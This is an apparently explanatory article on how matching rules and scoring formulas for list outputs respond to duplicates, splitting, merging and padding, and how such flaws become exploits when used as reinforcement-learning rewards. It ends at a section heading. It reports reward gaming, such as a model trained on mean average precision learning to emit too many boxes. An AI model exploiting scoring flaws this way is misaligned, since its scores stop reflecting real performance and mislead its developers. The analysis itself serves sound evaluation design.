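# Matching generated lists to reference lists: how the scoring rule rewards or punishes duplicates, splitting and padding

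## How a list of answers is scored against a reference list

Many tasks require a model to give several answers at once, such as naming every object in a photograph or listing every side effect reported in a medical article. Researchers grade the model's list by comparing it with a reference list, which they take as correct. The model's list contains n items, called predictions, and the reference list contains m items, called reference items.

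Right answers can differ from the reference list in wording and order, so the scoring program needs rules for matching them. Suppose the task is to name the objects in a picture, the reference list is "dog, bicycle, bench", and the model answers "puppy, dog, bike, tree". The rules must specify whether "puppy" and "dog" can both count for the one dog, whether "bike" is close enough to "bicycle", and how much "tree" should lower the score. Developers often use the score to train the model as well as to grade it, and training then reinforces whatever the rules happen to reward.

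### Four choices in every score

Any such score needs a measure of similarity between two items, a threshold for how similar they must be to match, a rule for forming pairs, and a formula that turns the pairs into one number. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) separates these steps for object detection, where a model draws boxes around things in an image. *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (Chen, Gantt and colleagues, 2023) shows that many language-processing metrics with different names are all built from a similarity, a constraint on which items may pair with which, and a normaliser.

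Similarity is a number from 0 to 1. For text, a crude measure is string equality, which treats "bike" and "bicycle" as being as different as "bike" and "tree". Text similarity can also come from embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) or from a language model acting as judge. For boxes and for masks, which mark an object's exact pixels, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equal squares that overlap by half have an IoU of only one third, because they share half a square and together cover one and a half.

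The threshold is the lowest similarity at which a pair counts as a match, and 0.5 is a common setting for IoU. A small change in similarity can make a score jump if it crosses the threshold. In *Maximum Matching Accuracy*, Stillwagon, VandeLoo and Forest (2026) enlarged the radius of one predicted circle from 169 to 170 pixels, and a score with a threshold of 0.5 went from 0 to 1. Reinke and colleagues note that, partly for this reason, computer-vision researchers commonly average their scores over ten thresholds between 0.50 and 0.95. Some scores don't use a threshold.

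T is the number of matches when each item can appear in at most one. Precision is T/n, the matched share of the n predictions, and recall is T/m, the matched share of the m reference items. F1, their harmonic mean, simplifies to 2T/(n + m). If the program accepts only "dog" and "bike" in the picture example, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. Soft F1 uses the same formula but replaces T with S, the sum of the matches' similarities.

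The formula alone can move the number a long way. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026), which scores generated lists of research papers' limitations, has a worked example with three predictions and four reference items. The best matching pairs all three predictions, at similarities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, for a total of 1.8. Dividing by the four reference items gives 0.45. Dividing by three, the largest number of pairs possible, gives 0.60, and counting only the exact match gives 0.25. (Soft F1, which that paper does not use, would come to 0.51.)

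### Greedy, Hungarian and best-match

The choice of pairs is where most of the trouble starts. Take two predictions, A and B, and two reference items, 1 and 2, with these similarities:

| | Reference item 1 | Reference item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prediction B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Greedy matching and Hungarian matching are both one-to-one, so each prediction and each reference item appears in at most one pair. Greedy matching goes through the candidates in a fixed order and never revises a choice. The similarity-first version takes the most similar pair, strikes out every other pair that includes either of its members, and repeats until no pairs are left. *The Complexity of Weighted Greedy Matching* (Deligkas, Mertzios and Spirakis, 2016) writes out this procedure. Here it takes A1 at 0.9 and strikes out A2 and B1. Only B2 is left, at 0.1, so the total is 1.0.

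Object detectors usually attach a confidence to each box, an estimate of the probability that the box holds a real object, so boxes can also be matched in order of confidence. The program gives the most confident box the reference object that it overlaps most, removes that object, and moves on to the next box. Reinke and colleagues call this the most common strategy in computer vision. Average precision, the standard detection score, also pairs boxes with objects this way. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) explains that when several boxes fit one object well enough, the most confident box gets the match and the others count as false positives, meaning predictions without a match.

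The two orders can produce different matches. Suppose an inaccurate box has confidence 0.95 and IoU 0.55, and an accurate box on the same object has confidence 0.60 and IoU 0.90. Confidence-first greedy matching keeps the inaccurate box, while similarity-first keeps the accurate one. A formula that only counts matches gives the same result either way, one match and one false positive, but a soft score records 0.55 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. Some programs instead match items in the order they appear in one of the lists. Stillwagon and colleagues built a matcher of this kind for comparison and note that reordering the same objects could change its score.

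Hungarian matching pairs each generated answer with at most one reference answer, and each reference answer with at most one generated answer, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. It is named after the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955.

1. Give every item a label, such that the two labels of any pair add up to at least that pair's similarity. The sum of all the labels is then a ceiling on what any one-to-one matching can total. *ApproxJoin* (2025) describes the usual start: each item on one side gets its highest similarity and each item on the other side gets 0. So A has 0.9, B has 0.8, and items 1 and 2 have 0.
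2. Allow only those pairs whose labels add up exactly to their similarity. At first these are A1 and B1, which conflict, since both need item 1.
3. Lower the labels of A and B and raise the label of item 1, all by the smallest amount that makes a new pair eligible. That amount is 0.1, and the new pair is A2.
4. Match again. A takes item 2 and B takes item 1, for a total of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

The labels are now 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, which also add up to 1.6. The matching's total has reached this upper limit, so no other matching can score higher. If the lists differ in length, blank items with similarity 0 can be added to the shorter one. The running time grows with the cube of the longer list's length, which is rarely a problem for lists of a few dozen items.

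Best-match scoring drops the one-to-one condition, so an item can be matched more than once. Each prediction is matched to its most similar reference item, and each reference item to its most similar prediction. Precision is the average similarity of these matches over the predictions, and recall is the average over the reference items. In the table, A and B are both matched to item 1, at 0.9 and 0.8, and items 1 and 2 are both matched to A, at 0.9 and 0.8. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.85. For the same output, soft F1 is 0.80 under Hungarian matching and 0.50 under similarity-first greedy matching.

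Best-match scoring never gives a lower score than Hungarian matching when both use the same similarities and the same averaging, because an item's most similar partner is at least as similar as the one assigned to it in a one-to-one pairing. *NoRA* (2026), a benchmark about what it is reasonable to do in situations shown in first-person video, reports both kinds of score for the same outputs. Every system scored lower under Hungarian matching. For most systems the two scores still correlated strongly across clips, so best-match scoring was more generous without much changing which clips were hard. The objection to best-match scoring is that several near-identical predictions can all match one reference item while others go uncovered, as *On the Evaluation of Answer-Agnostic Paragraph-level Multi-Question Generation* (2022) points out for lists of generated questions. That paper instead requires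 one-to-one pairs and finds them with the Hungarian algorithm.

### How much greedy matching loses

Similarity-first greedy always reaches at least half of the Hungarian total, a result that Deligkas and colleagues credit to Avis. *Greedy Matching* (2015) gives the counting step of the proof. If greedy missed a pair in the best matching, it had already taken another pair that shares a member with it and is at least as similar, because greedy takes the most similar pairs first. Each greedy pair has only two members, so it can rule out at most two pairs of the best matching. The best total is therefore at most twice the greedy total. In the table above, greedy reached 1.0 out of 1.6, or 63%.

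Greedy matching in order of confidence doesn't guarantee any minimum fraction of the best possible total overlap. If a confident prediction overlaps an object at 0.1 and a less confident one overlaps it at 0.9, the first is matched to the object, and the total can be a ninth of the best possible. A minimum overlap threshold limits this loss by excluding the weak pair.

Greedy and Hungarian matching tend to give similar scores on ordinary outputs. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case in which greedy matching pairs "Fatigue" with "Asthenia" at 0.90 and gets a mean similarity of 0.80, although 0.84 was possible. But a brief test on the paper's annotation lists found no noticeable difference. *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark on time-series data, reports that the two methods agreed on every row of its development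 sample, where lists typically had ten events or fewer.

Greedy matching looks less reliable on cell images. Stillwagon and colleagues took correct outlines of cells and gradually damaged them by swelling them, shifting them or merging neighbours. The gap between the greedy and optimal scores widened as the damage grew. So greedy matching seems safe when each prediction has one obvious partner, and less safe when several partners are about equally plausible. None of these comparisons used outputs from a model trained against the greedy score, and such training could make rare configurations common.

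### Before or after the threshold

A program can form its pairs first and then throw out the weak ones, or it can throw out the weak candidates first and then form pairs. These sound interchangeable. Take a threshold of 0.5 and these similarities:

| | Reference item 1 | Reference item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Prediction B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Hungarian matching on the full table compares A1 + B2 = 1.3 with A2 + B1 = 1.2 and picks the former. The threshold then removes B2, which leaves one match and an F1 of 0.5. If the program discards B2 at the start, the best that remains is A2 + B1, which gives two matches and an F1 of 1. The output is the same and the score doubles. (Similarity-first greedy takes A1 and ends with one match in either case.)

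Some scoring rules match items first and then apply a threshold, while others apply the threshold first. *STAR-OPD* (2026) extracts quadruples of target, aspect, sentiment and opinion from reviews. It matches them by running the Hungarian algorithm on the first three fields, then checks whether each pair is correct, including whether the opinion text passes a threshold. The stated reason is that leaving the opinion out of the matching gives steadier pairs. *Redefining Instance Matching* (2026), on image segmentation, admits only pairs above the threshold as candidates. *EviRover* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to mark the differences between two pictures, using a reward that drops pairs with an IoU below 0.1 and then matches the rest greedily by similarity.

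If the final score counts matches, it makes more sense to discard the pairs that cannot count before matching, because the program then never uses an item on one of them. The program still maximises total similarity, though, and on larger tables the pairing with the highest total may not have the most matches. *Where Research Ideation Begins* avoids this problem for its exact-match score by running the Hungarian algorithm a second time on a table of ones and zeros.

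### When every rule gives the same pairs

The matching rule makes no difference in panoptic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel of an image a class and, for countable things, an object identity, so that no two predicted segments overlap and no two reference segments overlap. In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) let two segments match only if their IoU is strictly above 0.5, and proved that each segment then has at most one possible partner.

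To prove this, let g be a reference segment and let p₁ and p₂ be two predicted segments. The union of g with either prediction is at least as large as g, so each prediction's IoU with g is at most the share of g that it covers. Since p₁ and p₂ do not overlap, these shares add up to at most 1. The two IoUs therefore also add up to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.5. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that one prediction cannot have an IoU above 0.5 with two reference segments.

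When each segment has at most one possible partner, greedy and Hungarian matching give the same result, but only if the program discards pairs below the threshold before matching. Suppose prediction p₁ consists of 60 pixels shared with reference segment g₁ and 29 pixels that make up a smaller reference segment, g₂. A second prediction, p₂, consists of the other 29 pixels of g₁. The IoU of p₁ and g₁ is 60/118, or 0.51, while p₁ with g₂ and p₂ with g₁ each have an IoU of 29/89, or 0.33. Hungarian matching on the full table selects the two weaker pairs because their total, 0.65, is higher than 0.51. The threshold then rejects both pairs, so the one valid match is lost.

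Kirillov and colleagues found that matches at an IoU of 0.5 or below are rare in practice, so the strict threshold excludes few matches in their setting. *The most general manner to injectively align true and predicted segments* (2022) shows that many other definitions of a match also guarantee one-to-one pairs. The proof does, however, depend on the ban on overlap. Boxes may overlap, so a detector can draw the same box twice, and each copy can have an IoU of 1. Phrases in a list don't occupy pixels, so they can be repeated too. In these tasks, the matching rule must specify how to treat the second copy.

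### Four ways to change a list without improving it

Duplication repeats an item, either exactly or slightly altered, as with "dog" and "puppy" for one animal. Splitting breaks one item into several, such as "wheel, frame, saddle" in place of "bicycle". Merging joins several items into one, such as "a dog beside a bench". Padding adds items that are unlikely to be right, or true but worthless, such as "air" in a list of objects. All four occur as ordinary mistakes, but they become exploits when they raise the score and training makes them more frequent.

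The effect of extra items on a score depends on its formula as well as its matching rule, as two scores for cell images show. One, SEG, averages over the reference cells only, so it does not penalise padding. When Stillwagon and colleagues added ten false cells to each image, nine times over, SEG stayed at a perfect 1.0. It also lets one predicted mask match several reference cells, which favours merging. Stillwagon and colleagues' own score uses optimal one-to-one matching, but it does not change when a redundant fragment appears inside a cell that already has a match, because it divides by the number of labelled pixels rather than the number of items.

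### From a score to training pressure

Language models usually learn a task like this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example outputs, and no list score is used. In reinforcement learning, the model, now called the policy, writes its own outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

A common method for the second stage is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of outputs for each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is applied to every token of that output, so outputs above the average become more likely and outputs below it less likely. Suppose four lists for one picture score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54, and the last differs from the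 others only by a repeated item that the scoring rule happens to reward. Its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. These advantages would be the same if the last list had scored 0.90, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. A flaw worth 0.04 may never come up in a benchmark, or it may raise all systems' scores about equally without changing their ranking. When the same rule is used as a reward, the flaw only has to raise one output's score above the others in its group, and later groups will then contain more outputs like it.

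Wrongly low scores also affect other outputs. Fan and colleagues warn that a score of zero is "not a neutral outcome" under this method, since it enters the group average and shifts the advantage of every other output for the same prompt. So when a segmentation tool failed to return a mask, they scored the predicted box instead. A respected benchmark metric can also do harm when used as a reward. *VLM-R1* (2025) rewarded a vision-language model with mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over object classes. The model learned to output too many boxes, and its results on evaluation benchmarks got worse.

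## What one more item earns under each scoring formula

Suppose a model has written n predictions, the program has matched them to the m reference items, and the similarities of the matches add up to S. If the model adds one more item, the list grows to n + 1, m stays the same, and S rises by some amount q. Whether the score goes up or down depends on q and on the formula.

Often q is just the new item's similarity to its partner, or 1 if the formula only counts matches. It can be smaller, because adding the item may force another item to change partners. In the first similarity table above, A alone scores 0.9. B's similarity to its partner is 0.8, but adding B raises the Hungarian total by only 0.7, to 1.6, because A has to move to its second-best partner.

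Under Hungarian matching q is never negative, since the old pairs are still available. The same is true of similarity-first greedy matching, because a reference item only changes partner for a better fit. Under other procedures, an added item can lower S. With confidence-first greedy matching, S drops when a high-confidence but inaccurate box takes an object from a better one. If the program applies its threshold after matching, an extra item can break up a valid pair, as p₂ does in the earlier example with two predicted segments. The derivations below cover only cases where q is zero or more.

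### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is S/m, so the new item adds q/m to it. This never lowers recall, so the best list under recall alone is the longest one the model can write. Precision is S/n, the average over the predictions, and it rises only if q is larger than the current average. A policy trained on precision alone would do best to give only its surest item.

Soft F1 is 2S/(n + m). With the new item it becomes 2(S + q)/(n + m + 1), and the condition for a gain is

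2(S + q)/(n + m + 1) > 2S/(n + m).

Multiplying out leaves q(n + m) > S, or q > S/(n + m). The right-hand side is half the current F1. So a new item raises soft F1 only if it adds more than half the current F1 to the matched total. With F for the current score, the whole change is

(2q − F)/(n + m + 1).

An item that matches nothing has q = 0 and lowers the score by F/(n + m + 1), while a perfect new match raises it by (2 − F)/(n + m + 1). At F = 0.8, a right guess raises the score one and a half times as much as a wrong guess lowers it, so guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 40%. At F = 0.2, the ratio is nine to one, and the chance only has to be above 10%. At F = 0, a wrong guess leaves the score at zero.

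The similarity measure can determine whether an irrelevant item raises the score. Suppose an embedding gives even unrelated phrases a similarity of 0.3, and the score has no threshold. An irrelevant item then has q = 0.3 as long as some reference item is unmatched, and it raises soft F1 whenever the current score is below 0.6. With a threshold above 0.3, the same item would lower the score.

### Why a weak policy gains more from guessing

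The half-F1 condition also appears in work on classifiers that give every possible label a probability and output the labels above a cutoff. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if the probabilities are accurate, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1.

The algebra above shows why. When a model considers candidates from most to least probable, adding one with probability p raises the expected matched total by p, so F1 rises as long as p is more than half the current F1. Once a candidate falls short, all later ones do too, so F1 has peaked, and the accepted candidates are those with a probability above half that peak. (This assumes the reference list's length, m, is known. If it is uncertain, the rule is only approximate for short lists.) *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same cutoff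 by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

F1 cannot exceed 1, so the best cutoff is never above 0.5, and for a weak model it is far lower. Suppose ten of fifty candidate labels for a picture are right, and a strong model ranks them so that nine of its top ten are right. Submitting those ten earns an F1 of 18/20 = 0.90, so the cutoff is half that, 0.45. The remaining forty candidates include only one right answer, so they are not worth adding.

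A weak policy cannot tell the candidates apart, so each guess has a 20% chance of being correct. Its expected F1 is 4/20 = 0.20 with ten guesses, 8/30 = 0.27 with twenty, and 20/60 = 0.33 with all fifty. It therefore scores best by listing all fifty candidates, five times as many as the strong policy lists, even though four out of five are wrong.

Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by outputting everything, however rare the right answers are. They also saw this in practice with a program that assigned subject headings to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. They chose the cutoff for each heading to maximise that heading's own F1. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.92 and the cutoff was 0.46. For "Platypus", the best F1 was about 0.0005 and the cutoff was half of that. The program attached several such rare headings to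 more than a third of the test documents.

In reinforcement learning, nobody sets a cutoff for including an item, but training on F1 creates a similar incentive. When the other outputs in a GRPO group score low, a longer list of guesses is more likely to beat them, so training encourages the most guessing on the inputs the policy handles worst. In theory, this incentive weakens as the policy improves, because a higher F1 raises the implicit cutoff.

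### EviRover: a low threshold and squared overlap

Fan and colleagues derived the half-F1 condition for the spot-the-difference reward of their model, EviRover. This reward is a soft F1 in which each greedily matched pair adds its squared IoU to S, so a box on a new difference raises the reward only if its squared IoU is more than half the current score.

Fan and colleagues deliberately set the reward's threshold at 0.1, below the evaluation's threshold of 0.5. At 0.5, a box that overlaps a difference at 0.3 would earn no more than a box in an empty corner, so the policy would get no signal that it was close.

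They also point out that the low threshold carries its own risk. If every match above 0.1 counted as 1, the policy could scatter loose boxes and collect full credit for any that happened to overlap a difference. Squaring the match score gives a near miss only a little credit. A match at 0.15 adds about 0.02, while a match at 0.9 adds 0.81.

The following table shows how much the weighting matters by giving the lowest IoU at which adding a box on a new difference does not lower the score. The threshold is 0.1 throughout.

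| Current score | Each match counts as 1 | Each match counts as its IoU | Each match counts as its squared IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

With squared IoU, the reward and the evaluation have the same cutoff for a useful box only when the current score is 0.5. At lower scores, some boxes that the evaluation counts as false still raise the reward, while at higher scores some boxes that the evaluation would accept lower it. At a score of 0.8, for instance, a box with an IoU of 0.55 adds 0.30 to S, less than the 0.40 needed to maintain the score, so a policy at that level would do better to leave out a difference that it can only locate roughly. EviRover scores far below 0.8.

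Fan and colleagues argue that greedy matching takes little computation and is stable, and that optimal matching would change the reward only in rare configurations. The computation argument seems weak, since their test images have about five differences each and the Hungarian algorithm is fast on lists of that size. The argument about rare configurations is better, because greedy and Hungarian matching can disagree only if some box overlaps more than one annotated region, and the differences in a puzzle usually lie apart.

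No ablation tests the threshold, the exponent or the greedy matching, so the available results reflect the whole training recipe. On 15 test images with 79 differences between them, F1 averaged over images was 0.008 for the base model, 0.179 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.266 after reinforcement learning, which covered several other tasks at the same time. EviRover also has a tool that shows a candidate region from both pictures side by side, and it is instructed to drop the candidate if the two views look the same. That check could reduce false boxes under almost any reward.

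### Duplicates in short and long lists

An exact duplicate adds no new match under one-to-one matching, so it has q = 0 and lowers F1 by F/(n + m + 1). This penalty is smaller for longer lists. One duplicate lowers F1 from 0.80 to 8/11, or 0.73, when n = m = 5 and S = 4, but only from 0.800 to 0.796 when n = m = 100 and S = 80.

The gain from a right guess shrinks by the same factor, so the half-F1 condition is the same for long and short lists. But a single duplicate has a smaller effect relative to the other variation between outputs when the list is long. Suppose each item is independently right with probability 0.8. F1 then varies between outputs with a standard deviation of about 0.18 for lists of five and 0.04 for lists of a hundred. One duplicate lowers F1 by 0.4 standard deviations in the short list and 0.1 in the long one. Since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the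 duplicate would have about a quarter as much effect on the advantage in the long list. Subtracting a fixed amount for each false positive doesn't solve this, because the spread of that reward grows with the length of the list.

In *PinGround*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by giving each box its own credit. Their method queries a vision-language model about many points in an image at once, and for each point the model returns the nearest matching object or "None". They calculated that, starting from a perfect list of n boxes, one false box lowers F1 by 1/(2n + 1) and one missed object lowers it by 1/(2n − 1). With one object in the image, a miss lowers F1 three times as much as a false box, while in a crowded image the two have nearly the same effect. If the image contains no matching object, one false box lowers F1 from 1 to 0. They then divided all the credits for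 an image by the largest one, so that mistakes in crowded images would not count for less.

After this stage of training, F1 was 1.8, 4.2 and 3.3 points higher on the three base models. Precision rose by 2.0, 7.3 and 6.3 points and recall changed by less than two points, so the training mostly removed false boxes. These figures compare each model before and after the whole stage, so they don't separate the effect of the credits from the effect of the extra training.

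Slightly altered duplicates are harder to deter than exact ones. Suppose a model has two plausible outlines for an object and cannot tell which the reference uses. One will have an IoU of 0.9 and the other 0.3. If it gives one box, the expected IoU is 0.6. If it gives both, Hungarian or similarity-first greedy matching picks the better one, so the object always scores 0.9. The second box adds 0.3 on average, which raises soft F1 whenever the current score is below 0.6.

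Squaring the IoU makes this kind of hedging more attractive. One box then has an expected value of 0.45 and two boxes have 0.81, so adding the second box raises the expected score if the current score is below 0.72. If every match with an IoU above 0.5 counts as 1, the second box adds 0.5 and raises the expected score at any current score below 1. Fan and colleagues write that unmatched and duplicate boxes strictly lower their reward. Exact copies do lower it once the score is above zero, but a second attempt at the same difference can raise it if it fits better than the first.

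### Dividing by the longer list

Some scores, including the reward in *Credit the Right Box* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), divide S by the larger of n and m. While the list is shorter than the reference, a new item changes such a score by q/m, as it does under recall, and junk leaves the score unchanged. Once the list is as long as the reference, the score behaves like precision, and a new item raises it only if q exceeds the current score. Junk and duplicates then lower the score more than they would under F1. With n = m = 5 and S = 4, a duplicate takes the score from 0.80 to 0.67.

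Suppose the model has correctly named six of ten reference items, for a score of 0.60. Four more guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, raise the expected score to 0.62. Under F1, the same guesses would lower the expected score from 0.75 to 0.62. To exploit the free places, the policy needs some idea of how long the reference list is, which it could learn if the training lists have similar lengths.

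The formula has a longer history in multi-target tracking, where a program estimates from radar or similar data how many objects there are and where they are. Schuhmacher, Vo and Vo (2008), in *A Consistent Metric for Performance Evaluation of Multi-Object Filters*, introduced a distance called OSPA, for optimal sub-pattern assignment. Lower values are better. In its simplest version it works as follows:

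1. Pair every point in the shorter list with a different point in the longer one, so that the total distance is as small as possible. No single distance counts for more than a limit, c.
2. Charge c for each point left over in the longer list.
3. Divide the sum by the length of the longer list.

In the paper's example, one list has ten points and the other has seven, each matched pair is 90 metres apart, and c is 200 metres. The distance is (7 × 90 + 3 × 200)/10 = 123 metres. If the similarity of a pair is 1 minus its distance divided by c, OSPA equals c times (1 − S/max(n, m)). OSPA therefore explicitly penalises a wrong number of items, but adding an item can't increase the distance while the generated list is shorter than the reference list.

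Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, demonstrate this with an example in which a tracker has found only one of two real targets. If the tracker also reports a false target far from both, the OSPA distance doesn't change. They also show that when there are no real targets, OSPA is the same for one false target as for any larger number.

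### A fixed charge for each error

Their alternative, GOSPA, drops the division. In the simplest version, each missed or false target adds c/2 to the total error, and each detected target adds its distance from the true position. The false target in the example now adds c/2. *Probabilistic Trajectory GOSPA* (2025) builds on the same separation of missed, false and badly placed targets.

A common training reward of this type is −(misses + α × false positives), where α sets the price of a false positive relative to a miss. If a guess has probability p of matching a new reference item, adding it removes p misses on average and adds 1 − p false positives. The guess pays if

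p > α(1 − p), or p > α/(1 + α).

With α = 0.3, the value in *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), this is 0.23. With α = 1 it is 0.5, the same as for GOSPA when the locations are certain. It also matters which items are penalized. *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023) describes a reward that deducts 0.3 for each duplicate box but nothing for a box on empty background.

With a fixed charge of α = 0.3, the cutoff is about 0.23 for both weak and strong policies. Under F1 the cutoff is F/2, which reaches 0.23 at a score of 0.46. F1 is more tolerant of guessing than the fixed charge below that score and stricter above it.

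A fixed charge also lets the model judge each item separately, which normalised scores do not. *Spooky effect in optimal OSPA estimation and how GOSPA solves it* (García-Fernández and Svensson, 2019) illustrates this with two possible targets, one in Madrid and one in Liverpool, each with a 40% chance of being real. To minimise the expected squared OSPA error, a tracker should report both. If new evidence raises the Liverpool target's probability to 90%, the tracker should stop reporting the Madrid target, although nothing has changed there. If the evidence instead lowers Liverpool's probability to 30%, the tracker should report neither.

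The best answer under OSPA also depends on the number of candidates. If each possible target has a 20% chance of being real, the tracker should report none of them when there are seven and all of them when there are eight. Under GOSPA, it should report any target that is more likely than not to be real, regardless of the other candidates. F1 also depends on the other candidates, but less strongly than OSPA. Lipton and colleagues note that a label with a probability of 0.1 is worth giving if it is the most probable in its batch. If many others have a probability of 0.5, the cutoff is about one third and the label should be left out.

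The drawback of a fixed penalty is that someone has to choose α. F1 avoids that choice, but its penalty for a false positive varies with the score.

### Splitting and merging

When a model splits an item under one-to-one matching, only one part can take the original item's partner. In the earlier example, n = m = 5 and S = 4, with four perfect matches and one wrong item. Replacing a correct "bicycle" with "wheel, frame, saddle", each at a similarity of 0.4, lowers S to 3.4 and lengthens the list to seven, so F1 drops from 0.80 to 6.8/12, or 0.57. Even if one part matched the bicycle perfectly, the other two would count as extra items, and F1 would be 0.67. Splitting helps only when the parts can match reference items that are still free, as they should if the reference list itself names the wheel, the frame and the saddle.

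Best-match scoring lets all the parts match the same reference item. For the same list, precision and recall both start at 0.80. If the three parts have a similarity of 0.4 each, precision is 4.2/7 = 0.60, recall is 3.4/5 = 0.68 and F1 is 0.64, so splitting still lowers the score. But some judges only check whether the reference supports an item, and they might give all three parts a similarity of 1. Precision then rises to 6/7, recall stays at 0.80 and F1 rises to 0.83, even though the model has found nothing new, because one correct item now counts three times in the precision average.

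Exact repetition has the same effect. Copying "bicycle" many times brings precision close to 1 and F1 close to 0.89, although the list still covers only four of the five reference items. Schuhmacher and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the Hausdorff distance, an older measure defined as the largest distance from any point in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. In one of their scenarios, a tracker reports several points close to each real object. The Hausdorff distance is 1 metre, which is close to perfect, while the OSPA distance is 160 metres out of a possible 200.

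Merging two items shortens the list by one, but it raises soft F1 only if the matched total falls by less than half the current F1. Merging two perfect matches under a one-to-one rule lowers the total by at least 1, so it never raises F1. Merging a sure answer with a doubtful one may raise it, because the expected loss is small and the list is shorter. A model can also put two guesses into one item, such as "a dog or a wolf". If the judge accepts that as a match for "dog", the second guess doesn't lower the score, because these formulas count items rather than claims.

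With best-match scoring, a merged item can also match several reference items. Suppose the reference list is "dog, bench" and the model answers "a dog beside a bench", which the judge rates at 0.9 against each. Best-match precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Under one-to-one matching, the merged item can match only one reference item, so soft F1 is 1.8/3 = 0.60.

### The rules against the four exploits

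The entries in this table are derived from the formulas, not from observing trained models. All rows except the last assume Hungarian matching. Duplication means adding an exact copy of a matched item. Splitting means breaking up a matched item when no unmatched reference item fits the parts and no part fits better than the whole. Merging means joining two perfectly matched items. Padding means adding an item that has probability p of being a perfect new match and is otherwise worth nothing.

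| Scoring rule | Duplication | Splitting | Merging | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, S/m | Free | Free if one part fits as well as the whole, otherwise a loss | Loss | Pays at any p above 0 |
| Precision, S/n | Loss | Loss | Loss, unless every item is right and the merged item still fits perfectly | Pays if p is above the current precision |
| Soft F1, 2S/(n + m) | Loss, smaller in longer lists | Loss | Loss | Pays if p is above half the current F1 |
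| S/max(n, m), as in OSPA | Free while n is below m, then a loss | Free while the longer list still fits within m and one part fits as well as the whole, otherwise a loss | Loss | Pays at any p above 0 while n is below m, then only if p is above the current score |
| −(misses + α × false positives) | Loss of α | Loss of α for each extra part, and more if no part matches | Loss of at least 1 | Pays if p is above α/(1 + α) |
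| Best-match F1 | Pays if the copied item fits better than the average prediction | Pays if the parts fit as well as the whole and the whole fitted better than average | Little or no loss if the merged item fits both reference items | About the same as soft F1, if the list has no duplicates |

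## Average precision in object detection, as a benchmark and as a reward

The formulas so far treat all the predictions in a list alike. Average precision also ranks the boxes by the detector's confidence in each one, so a false box near the top of the ranking can lower the score a lot, while one at the bottom does not lower it at all.

### How the COCO benchmark computes it

COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked objects from 80 categories. Its evaluation program has become the usual way to score a detector. A copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, works as follows for each category:

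1. In each image, sort the boxes by confidence and keep the first 100. Boxes with equal confidence stay in the order in which the detector listed them.
2. Choose an IoU threshold and apply confidence-first greedy matching, allowing only pairs that reach the threshold. Every unmatched box is a false positive, including a perfect copy of a matched one.
3. Pool the boxes from all images into one ranking by confidence. At each rank, compute the precision and recall of the boxes up to that point.
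4. Raise each precision to the highest value that occurs at the same rank or any later one, which removes the dips from the curve.
5. Read off the precision at 101 recall levels (0, 0.01 and so on up to 1), with 0 for any level that the ranking never reaches. The average of these values approximates the area under the precision-recall curve.
6. Repeat for the ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and average the results.

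Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the categories' average precision scores. AP50 is the version that uses only the 0.50 threshold. A category with no reference objects has no defined recall, so the program leaves it out of the mean.

### Why late errors are free

Without the smoothing in step 4, each correct box adds 1/m times the precision at its rank to the average precision, where m is the number of reference objects in the category. A false positive adds nothing and reduces the precision at every later rank, so it lowers the score only if a correct box comes after it.

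*Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten reference objects and ten boxes, nine of them right. If the wrong box has the highest confidence, average precision is 0.81. If it has the lowest, average precision is 0.90, the same as if the detector had left it out.

In a more extreme case, an image has two objects, the detector's first two boxes find both, and 100 duplicates follow. (COCO's limit would discard the last two duplicates.) Precision is 1 when recall reaches 1, and later boxes don't affect the curve, so average precision stays at 1.0. F1 for the same list is 4/104, or about 0.04.

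Now suppose the first box finds one of the two objects, the next 50 boxes are wrong, and the box at rank 52 finds the other object. With the first box alone, average precision is about 0.50. Adding the other 51 boxes raises it to about 0.52, because the last box contributes half of 2/52, but lowers F1 from 0.67 to 0.07.

Adding a box at the bottom of the ranking thus raises expected average precision if the box has any chance of being correct, just as it raises expected recall. The gain is smaller than under recall because the precision at that rank scales it down, but the extra box never lowers the score. Oksuz and colleagues point out that average precision therefore favours a confidence cutoff of zero and does not help a developer decide which boxes to show a user.

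### Hedging in published detectors

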